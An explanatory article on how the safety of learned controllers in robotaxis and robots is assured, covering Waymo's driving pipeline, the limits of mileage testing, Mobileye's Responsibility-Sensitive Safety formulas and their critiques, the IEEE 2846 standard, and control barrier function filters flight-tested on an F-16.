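# Safety of learned controllers in robots and self-driving fleets

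## Learned controllers, guardrails and fleets

A learned controller is software that turns sensor data into motion commands using a policy that engineers train on data instead of writing as rules. Driverless taxis and a growing number of robots run on such software. Nobody can check it line by line, so its makers add guardrails (mechanisms outside the controller that limit, change or stop what it does) and collect evidence that the combination is safe enough to use. When a driverless car's software finds no safe way forward, stopping is usually safe, because on most streets a stationary car with its hazard lights flashing does little harm. But if a hundred cars stop at once, they can block traffic across a city, including ambulances, even though each car did what its designers intended.

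### One control cycle

As a taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, comes up behind a parked delivery van with a pedestrian half hidden at the bumper, its controller repeats a loop many times a second. The loop begins with sensing. Cameras supply colour and detail, lidar measures distances with laser pulses, and radar tracks speeds and works through rain and fog. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the next steps. One network merges the recent readings into a set of objects (van, person, kerb) and into embeddings, long strings of numbers that encode whatever else about the scene proved useful in training. A second network, a vision-language model that Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, handles unusual scenes. Waymo's example is a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane beside it, where the car has room to drive on but it is more sensible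 to turn round.

Both networks feed a decoder, which predicts what everyone nearby will do next, including the chance that the pedestrian steps out, and plans a trajectory for the car. The trajectory is a path with timings, here a slight drift to the left and a lower speed. A separate layer of software checks it. The car then converts the trajectory into steering angle, brake pressure and motor torque, a step called actuation. The pedestrian has moved by then, and the loop runs again.

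A hand-written controller goes through the same stages, but an engineer writes its rules in lines such as "if a pedestrian stands within a metre and a half of the lane, slow to 20 km/h", which a colleague can find, question and change. A learned controller has no such line. Waymo trains its driving software partly by reinforcement learning. The software drives in a simulator and receives rewards and penalties for what it does, and the training process adjusts the network's internal numbers to improve its scores. The resulting "teacher" models are too big for a car's computer, so Waymo uses them to train smaller "student" models, one of which drives the car.

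The two designs are less distinct than this suggests. Earlier driverless cars used a chain of specialised modules for tasks such as detecting pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and engineers wrote the logic that joined them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses that design as "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale. Waymo also rejects the opposite extreme, a pure end-to-end network that turns pixels into steering commands. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds strong similarities between Waymo's approach and the way Tesla and Wayve describe theirs. The usual reason for giving up hand-written rules, set out in *How to train a self-driving vehicle* (2023), is that no designer can anticipate every situation a car will meet.

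A robot arm runs a similar loop in a smaller workspace. Suppose it must lift metal brackets out of a bin. In the traditional set-up, an engineer enters the coordinates of the pick-up point, the arm moves there, and the gripper closes. If the bracket lies three centimetres to one side, the gripper misses it. A learned controller takes the camera image and current joint angles, outputs the next small movement, then repeats the process with updated inputs to correct errors. Prediction is rarely a separate stage; any prediction of how a bracket will slide when the gripper touches it is implicit in the network. Conventional motor electronics carry out each movement. An arm's great advantage over a car is that it can usually freeze where it is, whereas a car at motorway speed must keep driving well for several more seconds before it can stop.

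### Why testing alone cannot settle safety

It is hard to establish whether such a machine is safe by running it for a long time and counting the accidents, partly because it can meet so many different situations. Twenty yes-or-no features of a street scene, such as rain, a cyclist, roadworks or low sun, already make more than a million combinations, and a real scene has far more than twenty features, most of them matters of degree.

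Nearly all of those combinations are harmless. Safety-critical events are rare and scattered through a space with a huge number of variables, a problem Liu and Feng (2024) named in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. As a result, a network has few examples of danger to learn from, and its testers have few on which to judge it.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculates how far a driverless car must be driven to show that it is safe, given how rare deaths are. Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car had the same death rate per mile, p, its chance of covering n miles without a death would be (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the car is no worse than a human, a tester needs that chance to fall below 5%, which takes roughly 3/p miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*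 puts the distance at 275 million miles without a fatal failure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it. Harder questions, such as whether the car is modestly safer than a human, would take billions of miles or more to answer. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence of safety before a car went on sale.

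Part of that conclusion is out of date. Waymo's cars covered more than 270 million miles without a driver through June 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026). The forecasting site FutureSearch puts the fleet's pace in late November at about 6 million miles a week, and at that rate 275 million miles would take about 46 weeks. Distance alone no longer prevents the simplest test, at least for a company that already carries passengers.

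The obstacle now is that the driving software keeps changing. The formula assumes one fixed p, but Waymo flags poor driving on the road, generates better alternatives, retrains, and releases new software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the technology may differ today from what it was when the cars recorded many of those miles. Discarding the old miles would be too strict, since an update aimed at roadworks probably leaves most other behaviour much as it was, but this is hard to confirm. An engineer can see which lines an update changed in hand-written code, whereas retraining can slightly shift every number in a network, and nobody can tell from reading those numbers which behaviour changed. Waymo itself concedes that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes decisions.

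Simulation helps with rare events. Waymo (2026) has built a simulator on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes, and can use it to stage a tornado or an elephant in the road. But simulations can be unrealistic. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) gives the example of a roundabout with one car circulating and another about to enter. If the distances between simulated cars differ from those between real ones, the simulator can understate how often the two collide, which makes the driving software look safer than it is. A simulator also helps only with dangers that a person or a search procedure has identified, and Waymo says that finding every edge case is impossible. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the company's cars, now in 15 American cities, keep meeting situations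 for which they have no script.

### The basic terms

No amount of testing can prove that a learned controller is safe, so engineers limit the damage a bad decision can do. The speed limiter on a rented van is a familiar guardrail. It caps the van's speed however hard the driver presses the pedal, and it works on any driver because it doesn't depend on the driver's reasons for accelerating.

Assurance is the evidence and argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A lift's inspection certificate, for example, is a small part of the evidence that the lift can safely carry eight passengers. According to *Vehicle-Conditional Split-Conformal Calibration for Risk-Budgeted Sub-Second Proxy-Triggered Vehicle Instability Warnings* (2026), assurance in robotics and driving increasingly combines mathematical certificates for the controller, monitoring while the machine runs, and evidence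 for a safety case, which is a structured written argument that the system is acceptably safe for its stated use.

A driverless car's "stated use" is called its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which its developer intends it to drive. A learner's licence that permits daytime driving and forbids motorways sets similar limits for a person. Safety evidence gathered inside the domain is a poor guide to safety outside it, so a company that adds snow or motorways must show that the car is safe in those conditions too.

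When an automated vehicle cannot continue its trip, it should reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A driver who feels faint and pulls on to the hard shoulder does the same. "Minimal" is relative to the circumstances. The shoulder is a better place to stop than the middle of a junction, but a car that has lost track of its surroundings may not be able to reach the shoulder.

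Before giving up on the trip, the car can ask remote staff for help. They answer its questions, such as whether the cones ahead close the whole street, but don't steer it directly. Reimer told Sataua that because of such staff he would call the cars "highly automated" and not autonomous. The staff can also be overloaded, since a team that comfortably handles ten questions at a time will keep most cars waiting when two hundred ask at once.

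### Three places for a guardrail

Developers can put a guardrail in the training of the controller, between the controller and the motors, or in the operation of the fleet.

Penalties for collisions and near misses during training make dangerous behaviour less likely but do not rule it out, and their effect in situations far from the training data is hard to predict. A release gate is a stronger safeguard because it keeps a new version off the road until it passes. Waymo says it deploys an improved driver only after using its safety framework to confirm the absence of unreasonable risk.

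A guardrail between the controller and the motors checks each decision as the machine makes it. Waymo's version tests every proposed trajectory in the control cycle against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks those that break a limit or risk a collision. It can block a bad path without anyone knowing why the network proposed it. How much protection this gives depends on how different the checker is from the planner. Waymo calls the layer independent, but also describes it as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning. In the company's 2025 account, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the shared part of the system fails to detect a row of cones, the planner and the checker may well both miss it.

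Guardrails in fleet operation act more slowly and less selectively. An operator can suspend service in a storm, cap the number of cars in a district, or close a class of road to the whole fleet. In November 2026, after its cars had entered closed freeway lanes, Waymo took its driverless service off freeways altogether. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes that removal as the remedy for the time being. It works without a diagnosis of the fault, but it stops safe freeway trips as well as unsafe ones.

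### Three kinds of failure

The simplest failure is an error by one machine. For example, glare might hide a cyclist from a car's camera, or a robot arm might grip a glass too hard because its force sensor has worn out. Engineers have the most experience with this kind of failure, and most guardrails on individual machines are designed to catch it.

The machines in a fleet share software, so they can also share its flaws. Engineers speak of a common-cause failure when many units fail at once because they share a component, a software version or a condition. Rivers reports that Waymo's two recalls of November 2026, one for entering closed freeway lanes and one for failing to stay stopped at police hand signals, each covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. Human drivers make both mistakes too, but not because of a flaw they all share.

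In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car might stall on one day in a thousand. If the stalls are independent, the city sees about one stalled car a day, which a tow truck can handle. If a shared fault causes them, the city could see none for two or three years and then a thousand in one afternoon. The average is the same in both cases, so a count of incidents per mile would not show the difference. However, one software update can repair a shared fault in every car. Waymo had already fixed one of its two faults that way before it filed the recall.

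In the remaining kind of failure, each machine acts acceptably, but their interactions cause trouble. A hundred cars may all take the same narrow street to a stadium because each chose the quickest route. Or each car in a line may brake a little harder than the one in front, until a car far behind stops for no visible reason. A line has string stability if such disturbances shrink as they travel back. These failures are emergent traffic patterns, which arise from many vehicles interacting and are not programmed into any single vehicle. A checker inside the car cannot catch them because it examines one trajectory at a time, and each trajectory is acceptable on its own.

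*Robotaxi，光会"开车"还不够* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that large numbers of Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco during a power cut and again during Independence Day celebrations, paralysing traffic. Cars that stop in a blackout share a cause, yet each stop may be defensible on its own, and the harm comes from many cars stopping at once.

### Deployment in late 2026

Fleets are now large enough for the collective failures to matter. Waymo provides more than half a million rides a week. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) cites state data showing that the company completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, about 51,000 a day. Its cars drive nearly half their miles without a passenger, so they add more traffic than the rides alone account for.

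Waymo's cars are also concentrated in a few cities. It has more than 1,200 in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, but only a few dozen in several newer cities, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026). Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Tesla is far behind in purpose-built vehicles, with 319 Cybercabs on the Texas register in early October, according to 虎嗅网.

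According to the same article, China has more than 4,000 robotaxis. The best-known service there, Baidu's Apollo Go, had reached 30 cities by October, including some abroad. Its cars drove about 34 million kilometres in the third quarter and had driven more than 390 million in total by the end of October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*.

Factory robots outnumber all of these by hundreds to one. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports 5 million in operation in 2025, after a year in which factories installed more than 600,000, and forecasts 655,000 installations for 2026. China accounted for 59% of the new machines. The figures cover all industrial robots, most of which still repeat motions that an engineer programmed, often behind a fence. Few use learned controllers so far, but the number is growing. These controllers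 are most useful in jobs that fences and fixed programs can't accommodate, where parts are jumbled and people work within reach of the arm.

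## Mobileye's safe-distance rules for cars

A guardrail that checks a car's planned path needs a test of whether the path is safe. The best-known published test is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance and self-driving systems. RSS provides formulas for the distance a car must keep from everything around it and specifies what the car must do when it gets closer than that.

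In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted rules that a regulator could read and that engineers could prove a car obeys. Like Kalra and Paddock, they rejected mileage as evidence of safety. Their target was one death per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers, and they estimated that demonstrating it would take about 30 billion miles.

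Engineers can add RSS to any driving policy, learned or hand-written, as a safety filter. The filter checks each command as the controller issues it and changes only those that would lead to an unsafe state. The RSS formulas define the boundary of the safe set, the states from which the car can still avoid harm. Control barrier functions do a similar job for other machines, with different mathematics.

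### The following distance

When one car follows another in a single lane, the rear car must leave enough room to stop even if the front car brakes without warning. The formula calculates that distance for the worst case.

The front car, travelling at speed v_f, brakes at B, the hardest braking that the rules allow for. It stops after v_f²/2B metres. The rear car, travelling at v_r, does not react for a response time ρ, and in the worst case it is still accelerating at a rate a. During that time it covers v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² metres and reaches a speed of v_r + a·ρ. Then it brakes at b, the gentlest braking the rules permit it, and needs another (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b metres to stop. The safe gap is the rear car's total distance minus the front car's:

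d = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as the rear car brakes more gently than the front one. After their speeds match, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds, the rear car can accelerate at 3 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 15.4 m before it reacts and 124.0 m while braking. The front car stops in 56.3 m. The safe gap is therefore about 83 m, or 2.8 seconds of travel. Most of this gap, 56 m, would remain even with an instant response, because the rear car brakes half as hard as the front one.

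When the gap falls below d, the situation counts as dangerous and the rear car must make a "proper response". During the response time, its only restriction is that it may not accelerate faster than a. It must then brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped it may not set off. The front car must not brake harder than B.

The proof that a car following the rules never runs into the one ahead uses induction over the trip. The car starts from a safe position, and it cannot collide while the gap stays above the safe distance d. When the gap shrinks to d, the car still has exactly enough room for the worst case, so the proper response ends without contact and leaves the car either safe again or stationary. The same argument applies to each later dangerous moment. The software calculates the limit that each neighbour imposes separately, and the car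 follows the strictest, so it does not have to predict what everyone on the road will do.

### Gaps and road capacity

A 5 m car with an 83 m gap in front of it takes up 88 m of lane, so a lane full of such cars moving at 30 m/s carries about 1,225 an hour. Traffic engineers usually put the capacity of a freeway lane between 2,000 and 2,400 cars an hour. Real lanes reach those flows at speeds below 30 m/s, but with the same braking figures, the flow in this example still peaks at about 1,740 cars an hour, at roughly 10 m/s (35 km/h).

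Human drivers fit more cars into a lane by keeping gaps that are dangerous by these figures. A car that brakes at 10 m/s² needs 45 m to stop from 30 m/s, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that highway drivers commonly follow much closer than that.

The result depends heavily on the assumed braking. These figures keep the speed, response time and acceleration of the example and change only the brakes:

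| Rear car brakes at (m/s²) | Front car brakes at (m/s²) | Safe gap (m) | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 64 | 1,560 |
| 4 | 8 | 83 | 1,225 |
| 4 | 10 | 94 | 1,090 |
| 4 | no limit | 139 | 750 |
| 6 | 8 | 42 | 2,310 |
| 8 | 8 | 21 | 4,130 |

The easiest way to recover the lost capacity is to have the rear car commit to braking at 6 m/s² instead of 4, which halves the gap. However, the United Nations regulation on automated lane-keeping treats any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, so a fleet tuned this way would match human traffic flow only by relying on emergency braking as its routine response to danger. Its cars would also have to brake that hard on a wet road with worn tyres.

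Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose the values in the rules, because B determines how hard every driver, human or robotic, may assume the car ahead can brake. If B is too low, the proof fails whenever a front car brakes harder than that. With no limit on B, the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. They would let the values differ between robots and people, and between dry roads and snow.

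When the standards body IEEE (2022) reviewed the field, regulations contained only two assumptions of this kind. Germany allowed an automated car to assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s², and the UN had set an emergency threshold. Where regulations set no value, the developer chooses one, and a developer who wants a brisk ride has a reason to choose a low B.

### Sideways movement, priority and hidden road users

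No car holds a perfectly straight line, so the sideways rule ignores small wobbles. In the worst case it considers, two neighbouring cars veer towards each other for the whole response time before they start to straighten up. The sideways distance is safe if a small margin would remain between them once both had stopped drifting.

Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, and the proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. If a car drifts towards another that is already alongside, both must stop moving sideways, but neither has to slow down. If a car catches up with one in its own lane, the rear car must brake. RSS uses the same test to tell a fair lane change from a reckless one. If a driver moves over with a safe lengthways gap, the car behind becomes responsible for keeping a safe distance, but a driver who squeezes into a shorter gap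 has broken the rule. If someone else fails to respond properly, a car following the rules must swerve or brake to avoid the crash, provided it can do so without causing another.

At junctions, RSS treats right of way as "given, not taken". A green light gives a car priority over cross traffic, but it must still stop if another car is stranded in the middle of the junction and there is room to stop. The same principle applies to pedestrians. A car approaching a crossing on green may assume that a person waiting at the kerb will stay there. If the person steps out while the car still has its safe distance, the car must brake, but the car is not responsible under RSS if the person steps out any later.

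The hardest rules to write were those for road users the car cannot see. A car pulling out past a building cannot rule out a hidden vehicle approaching at 200 km/h, and if it had to allow for one, it would never pull out. RSS therefore has the car allow for hidden traffic only up to a reasonable speed, which depends on the place and on who has priority. Similarly, the driving software may assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked car, such as a child, will not dash into the road. Human drivers assume roughly the same, but the assumption makes the safety guarantee weakest for the kind of accident people most want a self-driving car to prevent.

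### Whether an obedient car can cause a crash

Much of RSS's appeal comes from the claim that a car obeying it never causes an accident. Part of the claim is true by definition, because Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a road user responsible for a crash if it broke the proper-response rules. A car that follows those rules therefore cannot be responsible for any crash.

The RSS paper also proves a more substantial result, which it calls "utopia": if every road user obeys the rules, nobody collides. The guarantee is weaker in real traffic, where only some road users obey them. A car that follows the rules will still not run into the back of a car that brakes within the assumed limit, whoever is driving it. But a car hemmed in on a multi-lane highway cannot avoid a neighbour that swerves into it. Under RSS, some crashes are the fault of nobody involved. For example, the car ahead may swerve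 at the last moment and reveal a stationary vehicle. The car behind was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping its own distance, so it breaks no rule when it hits the stationary vehicle, and the car that did break a rule by swerving late is not part of the crash.

These rules assume that the car's measurements are correct. If the perception software misses a motorcycle, the car can't apply the distance formula to it or recognize that the situation is dangerous. Mobileye's answer is that at least two independent sensing systems should detect every object. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this reduces the data needed to validate perception to on the order of 100,000 hours. Their argument depends on the two systems failing independently, but heavy spray can degrade a camera and a lidar together, causing a common-cause failure within a single car.

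Road grip is harder still to account for, because the rear car needs an estimate of its own braking ability as well as the front car's. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) lists what can reduce braking ability: hot or wet brakes, worn tyres, a downhill slope, or a bend that uses up grip needed for braking. In snow, the front car may stop on a cleared wheel track while the rear car, a little to one side, slides on ice. At 25 m/s, the paper calculates a safe gap of about 40 m when both cars have good grip, and 695 m when the rear car is on ice and the front car is on a good surface. A single worst-case setting is impractical because it would require the larger gap even on dry roads.

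*Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) gives the example of a car that uses a learned model to estimate the front car's grip. The dangerous error is to underestimate this grip, though it is easy to assume the opposite. If the estimate is too low, the formula uses too long a stopping distance for the front car and gives too small a gap.

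Koopman and colleagues also found a flaw in the original derivation, which assumes that the rear car has the weaker brakes. If the braking rates in the worked example are swapped, so that the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² and the front car at 4 m/s², the formula gives a safe gap of zero. But the rear car keeps speeding up for half a second while the front car slows, and it closes by about 2.4 m before its stronger brakes bring its speed down to the front car's. The cars would therefore collide before reaching their calculated stopping points, even though those points are far enough apart. An agile robotaxi following a loaded lorry has this mismatch in braking, and the corrected formula adds a term to account for it.

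One of these critics, Weast, worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye at the time and paid for the research. To address the ice problem, the critics proposed dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat and dry" or "icy hill", and proving a safe distance for each. The car might then pick the wrong domain. They admit that this can look like moving the uncertainty from one place to another, and to some extent it is. But engineers can test a braking distance on a particular surface, and the car can use context to choose a domain. For instance, if a ball rolls into a residential street, the car should slow to a crawl in case a child follows.

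Other critics objected to the form of the rules. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that because Mobileye wrote them as equations of motion rather than in a formal logic, nobody can derive their consequences systematically. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers that objection for the longitudinal rule. It contains a proof, checked by the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars following the rule do not collide, and a method for turning the proved model into simulation code while preserving the proof. The proof does not cover sideways movement. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) argues that if each car has its own delay, two cars may calculate different times for when a situation became dangerous. This matters because RSS assigns responsibility by what each car did from that moment on.

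In *Vision Zero*, Mobileye's Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) accept that failed brakes, software bugs and undetected cars will still cause crashes. They propose RSS as an aid for human drivers, and estimate that it could eliminate about 99% of accidents if such failures stop it from working in one dangerous situation in a hundred. They assumed that failure rate rather than measuring it, and they call it far too high for a driverless car.

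The same paper has a better answer to the complaint that a formula that suddenly requires hard braking is itself a hazard. It replaces the abrupt stop with braking that starts earlier and builds up gradually. The paper compares this with ordinary automatic emergency braking, which acts when the time to collision, calculated from the current difference in speed, drops to about two seconds. That test allows a car to travel at 36 km/h three centimetres behind another, as long as their speeds are almost equal.

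Mobileye's defence is less convincing on traffic flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues contrast RSS with lower speed limits, which delay everybody, and say that their system would step in only when a driver is careless. But under the braking figures in the worked example, most drivers on a busy motorway count as careless. The claim that safety does not reduce road capacity holds only for parameters that let cars follow closely, and those parameters depend most on good brakes and grip.

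### The standard IEEE 2846

RSS became the starting point for an industry standard, IEEE 2846, which came out in April 2022. When the IEEE was planning the standard, Tom's Hardware's *IEEE to Develop Standard for AV Decision-Making Based on Mobileye RSS* reported that Baidu had already built an open-source version of RSS into its Apollo driving platform and that the parts supplier Valeo had adopted the rules.

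The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that a developer must take into account in a set of common situations, such as following another vehicle or nearing a junction with a blocked view. For a car following another, the only listed assumption is that the front vehicle brakes no harder than some maximum, which the standard does not specify. One company could assume 6 m/s² and another 10 m/s², and both could comply, although in the worked example their cars would keep gaps of 64 m and 94 m.

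A good assumption must cover behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", which IEEE defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition allows a wide range of assumptions. The working group's literature review found top speeds for pedestrians of 1.8 m/s walking, 4.0 m/s jogging and 12.4 m/s running across a junction. In 1.5 seconds, the walker covers less than 3 m and the runner more than 18 m, so a car that allowed for the runner at every kerb would hardly move.

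Later work has tried to supply the missing values. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the standard's method to derive numerical bounds on how other road users behave. IEEE published a recommended practice on how to find and validate values in 2024, and an amendment to the standard in 2025.

According to the scope statement on IEEE's working-group page, IEEE 2846 does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and compliance does not guarantee that the whole system is safe. The working group therefore went too far in its 2022 presentation when it said that IEEE 2846 was the only standard to offer a framework for acceptable risk, and that other standards only ensured that developers followed good practice. The standard does give developers a list of questions they must answer, and a regulator who asks for the answers will at least learn what the car's designers assumed.

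### Learned planners with separate checkers

IEEE gives an example design in which a planner proposes trajectories and a monitor checks them against the agreed assumptions. Several companies now describe their cars in similar terms, with a large learned model as the planner and a monitor that is supposed to catch its mistakes.

Waymo explains most fully why it uses a checker. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs its onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that "even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate". Waymo has its network output explicit objects as well as embeddings, partly so that the car can check its plans as it drives. The car can apply a distance rule to a van with a known position and speed, but not to an embedding, which is a string of learned numbers.

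Waymo calls its validation layer a "hard backstop" but does not publish the limits the layer enforces. In its accounts, Waymo does not say how hard it assumes a car ahead will brake, how often the layer rejects a trajectory, or what the car does then. Since the layer is partly learned, it isn't clear how much of it anyone could prove correct in the way Mobileye proves RSS.

Nvidia, which sells chips and driving software to carmakers, has a similar arrangement, but a different part of it is public. Nvidia's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* describes a learned driving model, Alpamayo, paired with "independent safety checks". In Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang lists the full system's parts as Alpamayo, a "policy and safety evaluator", conventional driving software and a safety operating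 system. The evaluator probably judges Alpamayo's plan, and the conventional software probably runs beside Alpamayo as an alternative, but the list does not include the evaluator's criteria for rejecting a plan.

Anyone can download Alpamayo 1, a 10-billion-parameter version for researchers, so outsiders can study the sort of planner Nvidia uses, but they learn much less about the checker. Nvidia earlier proposed its own safety rules, called Safety Force Field, and Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, accused Nvidia of copying RSS, Tom's Hardware reported. Neither description makes clear whether the current checker still uses those rules.

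Mobileye published the formulas for its safety checker, RSS, in 2017, but keeps its learned models private. Its *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate learned models for sensing, planning and acting, alongside RSS, a set of "core safety principles that don't need to be learned". A newer, slower layer reasons about unusual scenes. In Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shashua says this layer never steers or brakes and can only change the planner's priorities, for example by making the car more likely to yield. Mobileye does not consider the layer safety-critical.

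Mobileye's 2025 account does not include the values of ρ, a, b and B used in its cars. Without them, an outsider can learn little from the formula, since plausible values put the gap at 30 m/s anywhere from about 20 m to over 90 m. Mobileye (2026) announced that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had recommended its safety management system for driverless operation in March 2026. A safety management system is the way a company organises its safety work, so approving it does not confirm that the braking figures are right.

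Neither Waymo nor Mobileye says how often its checker overrules its planner. If the checker steps in every few miles, that suggests the planner relies on the checker to correct it. If it almost never steps in, the planner could be very good, or the limits could be so loose that no plan breaks them. Telling these apart would require knowing the limits as well as the number of interventions.

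## The control barrier function filter tested on an F-16

Mobileye's distance rules work only for road vehicles. For a drone, a robot arm or an aircraft, engineers often build the safety filter around a control barrier function, a formula that measures how far the machine is from breaking a limit. The filter then restricts how quickly that margin can shrink. In September 2024, a filter based on this idea flew on a modified F-16 while the pilot deliberately tried to break the limits it enforced.

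### How the filter works

The state of a machine, x, is the list of numbers that describe it at one moment, such as its position and speed. An engineer picks a function h(x) that is positive when the machine is safe, zero at the limit and negative past it. The safe set is then every state with h(x) ≥ 0. To keep the machine inside, the filter restricts how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

The function α is zero when h is zero and grows as h grows. This means h can fall quickly well inside the safe set, but only slowly near the edge and not at all at the edge, so a machine that starts inside stays inside. The usual choice is α(h) = γh, where the gain γ is a constant. Then h(t) is at least h(0)·e^(−γt), which approaches zero without reaching it.

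The command u determines how the state changes, and therefore how h changes. Many times a second, the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

choose u to minimise ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

If the requested command meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged. Otherwise, it issues the nearest command that does. For a large class of machines the condition is linear in u, so finding that command is a quadratic program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly. *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs* (van Wijk, Daş and colleagues, 2025) gives an explicit formula for the filter's output when the commands have no upper limit.

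A simple example is a robot that drives towards a wall and must stay at least 0.5 m away from it. We assume for now that the robot can change speed instantly. If d is its distance to the wall in metres, then h = d − 0.5, and driving at speed v makes h fall at rate v. With a gain of 1 per second, the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. If the controller always commands 3 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 3.5 m from the wall. It then limits the speed to 2 m/s at 2.5 m and to 0.5 m/s at 1 m. When the robot is 2.5 m from the wall, h is 2 m, and it shrinks to 0.74 m after one second and 0.10 m after three. With a gain of 2 per second, the robot could stay at 3 m/s until it was 2 m from the wall, but the filter would then slow it more sharply.

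### Adding the stopping distance

Real robots have limited braking power. If this one can decelerate at no more than b = 1 m/s², it will crash even with the filter just described. The filter allows a speed of 3 m/s at 3.5 m from the wall, but stopping from that speed takes 4.5 m, so the robot hits the wall at 1.4 m/s with its brakes fully on.

The mistake is that h depends only on distance. A fast robot and a slow one at the same spot get the same score, although only the slow one can stop in time. Braking from speed v takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, which is a distance of v²/2b, and h has to subtract it:

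h = d − 0.5 − v²/2b

With this h, full braking keeps the margin constant, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the remaining space. So some command meets the condition even at the edge of the safe set, and the filter never needs more braking than the robot has. The highest safe speed is now 2.4 m/s at 3.5 m, 2 m/s at 2.5 m and 1 m/s at 1 m. The filter also starts braking early. At 3.5 m and 2 m/s, h is 1 m, and with a gain of 1 per second the filter requires at least 0.5 m/s² of braking, half of what is available. Mobileye's following-distance rule contains the same v²/2b term for the rear car.

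There is no such simple formula for an aircraft, because it cannot stop and the room it needs to turn away depends on its speed, its bank angle and how fast it can roll. Backup barrier functions replace the formula with a simulation. The engineer chooses a backup manoeuvre and a small set of states in which that manoeuvre keeps the machine safe indefinitely. In every cycle, the software simulates a few seconds of the manoeuvre from the current state. If the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in the small set, the current state is safe, and h is the smallest margin along the path. This method gives the stopping-distance formula again for the robot and the wall when the backup is full braking.

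The method stays within the machine's real limits, but the backup manoeuvre limits the size of the safe set, and a poor manoeuvre makes the filter step in too early. The method also takes a lot of computing, because the optimisation requires calculating how a small change in the current state would change the whole simulated path. For a machine whose state has n numbers, Van Wijk and colleagues count n + n² differential equations to solve at each time step, which is 72 equations when n is eight.

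### The flights

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe the F-16 tests. Their filter, which they named Guardrails, simulates a backup manoeuvre to find h but skips the optimisation. It mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

u = (1 − λ)·u_pilot + λ·u_backup, with λ = e^(−β·max(0, h))

λ is close to 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies normally, and rises to 1 at the limit, where the backup manoeuvre has full control. The constant β sets how late control shifts to the backup. The aircraft model has eight state variables, so blending requires only eight equations instead of 72. However, the blended command is generally not the safe command closest to the one the pilot wanted.

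The aircraft was the X-62 VISTA, a two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Working with the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, the team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights between 9 and 20 September 2024. An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, and the paper's introduction discusses supervising AI-based flight controllers as well as people. In the reported flights, however, a human pilot issued the commands, rather than a learned policy or a conventional autopilot. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn to whichever side was shorter.

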